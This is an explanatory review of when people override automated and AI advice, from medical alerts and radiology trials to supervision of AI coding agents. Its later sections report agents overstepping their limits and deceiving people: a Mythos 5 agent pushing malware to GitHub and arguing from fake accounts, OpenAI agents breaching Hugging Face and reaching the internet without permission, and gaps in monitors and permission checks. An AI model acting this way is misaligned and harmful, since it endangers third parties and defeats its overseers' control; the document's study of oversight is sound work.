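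This arithmetic is too harsh on doctors in one respect, because dismissing an alert can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. The most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient, so many of them accepted that the danger was real and chose to manage it another way. That is a good reason if the monitoring happens. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate dismissals to more harm.

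Doctors receive so many alerts that it is hard to read them carefully. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted about 4.4 million at two Saudi hospitals. For inpatients, there were 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Doctors dismissed 95% of all alerts and recorded no reason for 38%. People who see mostly useless warnings start to dismiss the useful ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

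Poly and colleagues recommend revising the kinds of alert that doctors usually dismiss for good reason, including those for allergies and duplicate drugs. But in the Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that doctors most often dismissed wrongly. A hospital should therefore check its own records before switching off a type of alert that other hospitals found useless.

### Departures from a stroke guideline

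Doctors also depart from paper formulas such as the CHADS2 score, and one research team has reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether they should. The score estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes about five times as likely. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. Guidelines recommend using the score to decide who should receive a blood thinner. In the years studied, this was usually warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding.

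Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed nearly 5,800 doctors who treated about 113,000 American veterans between 2002 and 2013. The study searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the guideline's risk score, to separate doctors who did not know the guideline from those who knew it and departed from it. After the first mention, the prescribing rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk patients. Doctors who knew the score still went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

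To find out whether these departures helped, the researchers pooled data from eight randomised trials and used machine learning to estimate how much warfarin would lower each veteran's risk of a stroke. The estimated benefit ranged from about three percentage points for patients near the bottom to six for those near the top. Doctors had chosen patients about as well as random selection would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A better score, based on all the trial evidence about who benefits, would have prevented 22% more. The first version of the study, by Abaluck and colleagues (2020), gave that figure as 24%.

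These estimates depended on how warfarin's harm varies between patients, which the trials could not show. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues compared two possibilities. Warfarin might add the same bleeding risk, on average, for patients who benefit a lot and those who benefit little, or it might multiply each patient's existing risk. The difference matters because the veterans with the most to gain from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding without it.

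Warfarin might lower one patient's risk of stroke by six percentage points and another's by three. If it adds two points of bleeding risk for everyone, the first patient should have priority. But it might instead double each patient's existing bleeding risk, from 8% to 16% for the first and from 2% to 4% for the second. The first patient would then avoid six points of stroke risk but take on eight of bleeding risk, while the second would avoid three and take on two. If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, only the second should take the drug in that case.

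None of the doctors in the researchers' simulation did better than the CHADS2 score under the first assumption, but more than 90% did under the second. Strictly following the score could even be worse than choosing patients at random. The veterans' average bleeding risk was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% among untreated patients in the trials, so doctors were often treating frailer people than researchers had tested the drug on. Doctors also seemed to weigh the risk of bleeding, which the score does not include.

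Chan, one of the researchers, reports that ranking patients by the combined judgment of many doctors did better than strictly following the known guidelines. Like the averaged ratings in Goldberg's study, this result does not show that each doctor was right to depart from the guidelines. The case also shows that a formula can easily appear better than doctors when the comparison leaves out the harm they were trying to avoid.

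### Radiologists who saw the AI's reading

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how doctors combine an AI's judgment with their own. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and give the probability of each abnormality. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. Some read the same patient's X-rays with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's judgment changed.

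The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By this standard the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 0.88.

Radiologists who saw the AI's figures moved about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's advice improved readings when its prediction strongly indicated that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when the prediction was uncertain. Paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

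The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers' best-fitting model of their behaviour is roughly

log odds with AI = 0.26 × (AI's log odds − log odds for an average patient) + 0.88 × own log odds.

The odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. For two independent readings, both weights should be 1.

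Underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI's advice, but treating the advice as independent of her own reading can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has an abnormality, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI puts it at 30%. If the AI usually gives 50% for X-rays with such a shadow, 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she compares it only with the average risk of 10%, and by the formula above she raises her estimate to about 50%.

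The real readings followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities than they did without the AI, although correctly combining its probability with their own assessment would have lowered them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation in words, also found that people put too much weight on their own first assessment.

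Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each case if radiologists keep making these mistakes. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen the AI's answer. Letting a radiologist review the AI's answer, the usual form of human oversight, was rarely best. Better training could change this, because an ideal reader would gain a lot from seeing the AI's answer alongside the case.

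The experiment used old cases and a fairly old model, and results from real clinics can be better. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a German study in which radiologists who could choose to consult an AI found more breast cancers without more false alarms.

### Doctors working with language models

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Doctors with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those without it, whose median score was 74%. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so the doctors who had it could have raised their scores by copying its answers. Because the trial compared only final scores, it could not show whether they had rejected good advice, asked poor questions, or failed to read the replies.

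Some of the same researchers then tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. The trial randomly assigned doctors either to see the AI's analysis first or to answer with ordinary resources before seeing it.

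| Who diagnosed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's lead over the doctors who used it was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and the AI alone did about equally well in both, so the new way of working probably explains much of the doctors' improvement. But the two trials had different doctors, who were not randomly assigned between them.

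Some doctors gave their own answers before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13, so changing their answers helped on the whole. We can't tell from the scores whether doctors were right when they refused to change, because an unchanged score could mean that the doctor agreed with the AI, rejected a mistake or ignored good advice.

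The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. Because the AI was partly repeating the doctor's opinion, a doctor who took its agreement as confirmation would be making much the same mistake as the radiologists.

Handler describes two studies from 2025 with encouraging results. In a randomised trial, doctors who had an AI as well as standard resources made better treatment decisions than doctors without one. In Kenya, the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI tested a system that reviewed urgent-care visits in the background. The system reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients.

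The Kenyan study is more relevant to ordinary medicine than any set of written cases, because its clinicians were treating real patients under normal time pressure. But both results compare the quality of care with and without AI, and don't show whether clinicians were right when they rejected its advice.

### Following an AI that is wrong

The doctors in these trials often did better when they moved towards the AI's answer, but in other experiments doctors accepted its mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with an AI's suggestion. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and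 45.5% for very experienced readers.

Because the researchers planted the errors, these figures can be turned into totals:

| Who rated the 40 mammograms | Correct on the 28 with right advice | Correct on the 12 with wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Inexperienced readers | about 22 | about 2 | about 25 |
| Very experienced readers | about 23 | about 5 | about 28 |

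The very experienced readers corrected nearly half of the AI's errors, but they also gave wrong ratings in about five cases where its advice was right. Overall, they were about as accurate as the AI, which was wrong 30% of the time. The inexperienced readers did worse than the AI. Readers with the same habits would compare less well with a more accurate AI, because they would have fewer errors to correct.

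These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a radiologist who can't tell whether an AI is right can give it too little weight when it is and too much when it isn't.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians read eight chest X-rays with written advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a person, though people had written all of it. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate under either label.

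Physicians may keep following a system even when their own results contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked people who reported working as doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After deciding whether to treat each patient, participants learned whether that patient had recovered.

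In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 participants, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, participants rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
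| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness for both | 50 | 0 |

Participants had the evidence they needed to reject the labels. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "barely sensitive" ones, and about 70% of those treated in each group recovered (about 19 and 12 patients). But participants treated all but about three of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they learned little about how much the drug helped that group.

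Trust in the AI can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings were almost the same for a drug that worked and one that did nothing. Participants seem to have noticed that most treated patients recovered and paid little attention to those they had left untreated. In an earlier version of the experiment, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers did not attribute the labels to an AI. In the newer version, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than other physicians did.

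Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the labels may have been sensible for an unfamiliar disease. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. The physicians also had no patient history, symptoms or test results to examine. A doctor in practice would have more chances to notice a mistake but would get less complete feedback, because many patients never return to report how they fared.

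### Attempts to make errors easier to spot

One proposed remedy is for the AI to explain its advice. Researchers tested this with images of skin conditions in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Members of the public and primary care physicians diagnosed the images with the help of an AI's answer. Some also saw an explanation written by a language model, and others saw pictures of similar conditions.

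For the public, explanations increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with an explanation lowered it by 21.1%. People also became more confident in their wrong answers. The explanations sounded plausible and often referred to features that were hard to see in the image, so laypeople could not easily check them.

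Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% when they saw only the AI's answer and by 17.7% when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did give physicians a better sense of when they were likely to be right, which could help them override the AI only when they have good grounds.

Physicians do not always resist wrong advice from AI. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Experienced clinicians may also gain less from AI than beginners, though the studies disagree.

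Another remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with all of an AI's predictions, and with some of them withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. The test conditions also favored withholding, because the researchers knew the right answers and withheld every wrong prediction, along with only a few correct ones. A real system can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

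### Lost skill

A doctor who is good at catching an AI's errors may get worse at it after several years of working with one. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas during colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the AI, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of these examinations before and about 22% after. If the patients were similar, doctors working without the AI were missing roughly a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

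Bainbridge's argument about automated plants would predict this fall, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of it. Handler describes the concern as reduced vigilance after long use of AI, which is slightly different from lost skill. A doctor who had become less attentive might recover quickly if reminded that the AI was off, while one who had lost the ability to recognise adenomas would need practice.

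Either problem makes a doctor a weaker check on the AI. If she no longer searches the parts of the screen the AI leaves unmarked, she will catch its false alarms but not the growths it misses. Hospitals could measure this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking how many adenomas they find.

### Who answers for the decision

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that a doctor's review of an AI's output is not a dependable safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such a review. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that relying on it assumes clinicians who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems they can't see into. They think this shifts responsibility for safety from the companies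 that develop AI to the doctors who use it.

In one example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

Liability can therefore give a doctor a different break-even ratio from her patient's. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy, the doctor should override an AI that recommends a biopsy when she is more than 91% sure that the lump is harmless. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer seem 50 times as bad to her, she will override only when she is more than 98% sure. Patients whose lumps she is between 91% and 98% sure are harmless will have biopsies they would be better off without.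 Probation officers nearly always changed risk scores upwards, perhaps from a similar fear of blame.

Junior rank may also discourage overrides. Clinicians interviewed for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a study of AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, worried that junior colleagues would lack the confidence to overrule the AI. The mammogram experiment suggests they were right, because the least experienced readers followed wrong advice most often.

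The experiments support Toro-Tobon and colleagues' claim that doctors can't guarantee safety, but they don't show that doctors' review is worthless. Even in the mammogram study, very experienced readers corrected almost half of the planted errors. A check that catches half of a system's errors is valuable if it seldom changes correct answers to wrong ones and if nobody designs the rest of the system as though the check caught every error.

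Much of the medical profession still wants the physician to have the final say. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expected physicians to keep their authority and responsibility when AI takes over some tasks. One argument is that doctors who disagree can question each other and may find each other's mistakes, while an algorithm can't properly justify its reasoning. Language models weaken this argument because they can discuss a case, but the skin study shows that a fluent justification may be wrong.

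In surveys, most doctors and medical students favor human judgment when a physician and an AI disagree. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reports that in 18 studies, between 64% and 86% of respondents said that physicians who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgment or consult a senior colleague. *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that 82.5% of 833 students thought the physician's judgment should prevail even over a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% thought the algorithm's should.

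These surveys record what people think doctors would or should do, but the experiments suggest that many doctors would follow the machine. The students' answer is also hard to defend as a general rule if the goal is accuracy. When an algorithm has proved more accurate than physicians, a physician who overrules it needs a reason to think this case is different, as Meehl argued about formulas.

Another justification for a physician's authority is that patients need someone who can answer for a decision. Accountability becomes harder to arrange if hospitals follow the calculations of Agarwal and colleagues and let AI read some X-rays alone. Clinicians in the feeding-tube study said full automation would require the AI to take over "full responsibility" for the assessment. Software can't be sued or lose a licence, so a hospital or developer would have to accept the liability that now falls on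 the doctor.

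## People supervising AI agents, 2025–2026

An AI agent takes actions itself, unlike the AI systems in the medical trials, which gave an answer and left the doctor to act on it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. It works through a task in many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an app, for example, it searches the code, edits files, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail, sometimes for hours.

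A user can make an AI agent ask before each action and refuse the actions she doesn't want. She can also ask for a plan first and reject it, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. These are all case overrides, because the agent stays in service. An organisation might go further and impose a system halt by shutting down all its agents, stopping the training of a new model or withdrawing one from release.

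### Approving one action at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, just as a high rate of dismissed drug alerts doesn't prove that doctors are. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests.

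Anthropic tested how carefully people read an AI agent's permission requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands past a separate AI model that automatically reviews an agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them (89%).

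Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human's effect on the check's results depends on whether she can block commands it allows or release commands it blocks. If commands had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the check alone. If testers could instead have released blocked commands, and had approved the same ones as they did in the experiment, 800 dangerous commands would have run. People might be more careful after seeing that a check has blocked something, but the experiment didn't test this.

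The testers also tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the check. They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 it allowed, but they refused only six. A second reviewer helps much less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits alert fatigue in hospitals and what Bainbridge wrote about watching a process in which almost nothing happens. But testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

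### How much the experiment can show

Anthropic published these results on 7 August to defend a change to its product. A week later, the automated check replaced permission requests as the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The company designed the comparison and chose which results to publish, but small flaws in the design could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because a dangerous command in an environment built for the study threatened nothing the testers cared about. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read commands more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

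A planted command also differs from a natural error, in which the agent is usually trying to do what the user asked and the harmful step can look like sensible problem-solving. For the earlier article, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user had not authorised. Some were included because an employee had refused the action. The check missed 17% of the 52 cases, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

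A user is well placed to catch this kind of mistake because she knows whether she meant "clean up the old branches" to include the copies her colleagues use, while the check has to infer that from what she typed. In the experiment, knowing their own intent helped testers little because the planted command was dangerous whatever they wanted.

The experiment doesn't show what share of the testers' refusals were correct, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests they refused. The automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions taken from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. Such a mistake usually does little harm, since the agent looks for another way to do the job.

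Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% when they used the check. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagging more harmless sessions in one mode would also lower its percentage, making it look safer even if both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

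Anthropic accepts that its automated check may be worse than a person who actually reads every request. The earlier article called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the August article still recommended reviewing such changes personally. But many users had already stopped reviewing requests, so for them the check did not replace human review. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a request, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

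Under the new default, Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users see far fewer requests this way, and a larger share of them deserve attention. Hospitals switch off useless alerts for the same reason. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

### Rejecting plans and interrupting work

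Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refused single actions. A plan is easier to judge in some ways, because users see it before the work begins and can compare it with what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Judging a single command may require technical knowledge of what it will do.

Programmers may reject sound plans because they prefer a different approach or have changed their minds, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure the share of plans that were bad. Nobody has compared the rejected plans with what the users did instead. Still, users who reject this many plans are evidently reading them, whereas the approval figures for single actions don't show whether users read what they approve.

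Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

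One reading is that people learn to supervise better by no longer checking routine steps and saving their attention for when something looks wrong. They would then resemble the sales forecasters, whose large adjustments did more good than their small ones.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but users who have turned off approval requests can only interrupt, so some interruptions simply replace refusals. Experienced users also set more ambitious tasks. If their turns last twice as long, interrupting at the same rate per minute would nearly double the share of turns they interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The study counted interruptions but did not establish how many prevented a mistake, and many may only have given the agent information it needed.

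OpenAI has measured something similar among its own staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People were evidently contributing to the harder tasks, but the figure leaves out tasks that failed despite an intervention or because of one. Like Anthropic's figures, it comes from a company that sells agents.

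### The student who found malicious code

In 2026, agents exceeded their authority in several tests run by their developers or evaluators. In one, the people who prevented the worst outcome did not know they were dealing with an AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

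In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent submitted a change containing hidden malware to an open-source program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program's maintainer decides which changes to accept, and anyone who later installs the program may receive the accepted changes.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, found the change while looking for projects to improve his CV. According to a Reuters interview in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, he posted a warning, and two users replied in detail that he was wrong. Both accounts belonged to the agent. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's messages: "I don't think your warning is fair".

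SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer reached the same conclusion and rejected the change.

Demir had a better reason for standing firm than confidence in his own judgment, because he had run the code and no argument in the discussion could change that evidence. The two accounts seemed to confirm each other, but their agreement had a single source, as did the agreement among Petrov's satellites. Demir also consulted an AI model from the company that made the agent, so this was not simply a human judgment against a machine's.

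AISI noticed separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team received an alert about unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came late. The most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

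AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Chance also helped, since Demir had no duty to inspect that program and was there because he had failed to get an internship.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to exploit software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of this sequence, and Help Net Security adds the final shutdown:

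| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
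| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and shuts down a service used for training |

People at OpenAI saw warning signs nearly eight weeks before anyone stopped the tests. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the extent of the agents' communication. The decisive information didn't reach the people who could act on it, as with the engineer's memo before Three Mile Island.

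The response on 5 July also resembles the repair of the Lion Air aircraft between its last two flights. OpenAI's security team closed one route and removed exposed credentials, and testing then resumed although the underlying behaviour had not changed.

No one approved the agents' individual actions during these tests, so a case override was hardly possible. OpenAI had a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these agents. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

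OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If letting a real attack continue is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, it makes sense to let the agents carry on only when the alert is more than 98% likely to be false. Few people could be that sure after half an hour, so pausing by default is reasonable. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

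### Finding the incidents nobody noticed

Agents usually leave transcripts, so their failures are easier to count than nuclear false alarms or pilots' unreported recoveries. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during security tests that a partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic then searched an archive of transcripts for other incidents. *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and that the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but people could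 read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and a reviewer from the same family of models may share the blind spots of the agents it reviews.

Outsiders found some of the later incidents. The evaluation firm Transluce reported an unsuccessful attempt by AI agents to enter a US Department of Education website without permission, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, a Romanian news report. Transluce believed the agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Much of this activity had evidently gone unnoticed, or at least unreported, when it happened.

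### Pauses as system halts

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

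The company used the time to better isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. It described the cost as great but gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

In September, despite the August measures, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start at 20 September.

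During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. This is the best evidence that either pause did some good. The benefit came from the search, which OpenAI could have done without pausing, but the models in training would then have been running in an environment with those flaws.

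Outside evidence on the repairs is limited. On 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart, and it has said it expects to pause again.

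It is hard to tell whether either pause was worthwhile, because nobody saw what the models would have done if OpenAI had kept training them. Judges' decisions to detain defendants are hard to assess for the same reason.

OpenAI's security tests may also exaggerate how dangerous a model would be to the public. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during such tests more than a hundredfold. A model that often exceeds its authority in a laboratory might therefore rarely do so in public use. But far more people would be using it, so even a rare failure could happen many times a day.

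## What the record predicts about overruling highly capable AI

The records from courts, hospitals and chess servers each cover one kind of system. To look for a more general pattern, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, so most of the experiments tested something close to a right to override.

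The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code. To put the results on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Many experiments supplied several of the 370 comparisons, so the statistical model allowed for the overlap between those from the same experiment. The researchers mainly compared each team with the person or the AI, whichever had done better alone.

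| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one. But adding a person to an AI helped only on tasks where people were already better than the AI. Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone.

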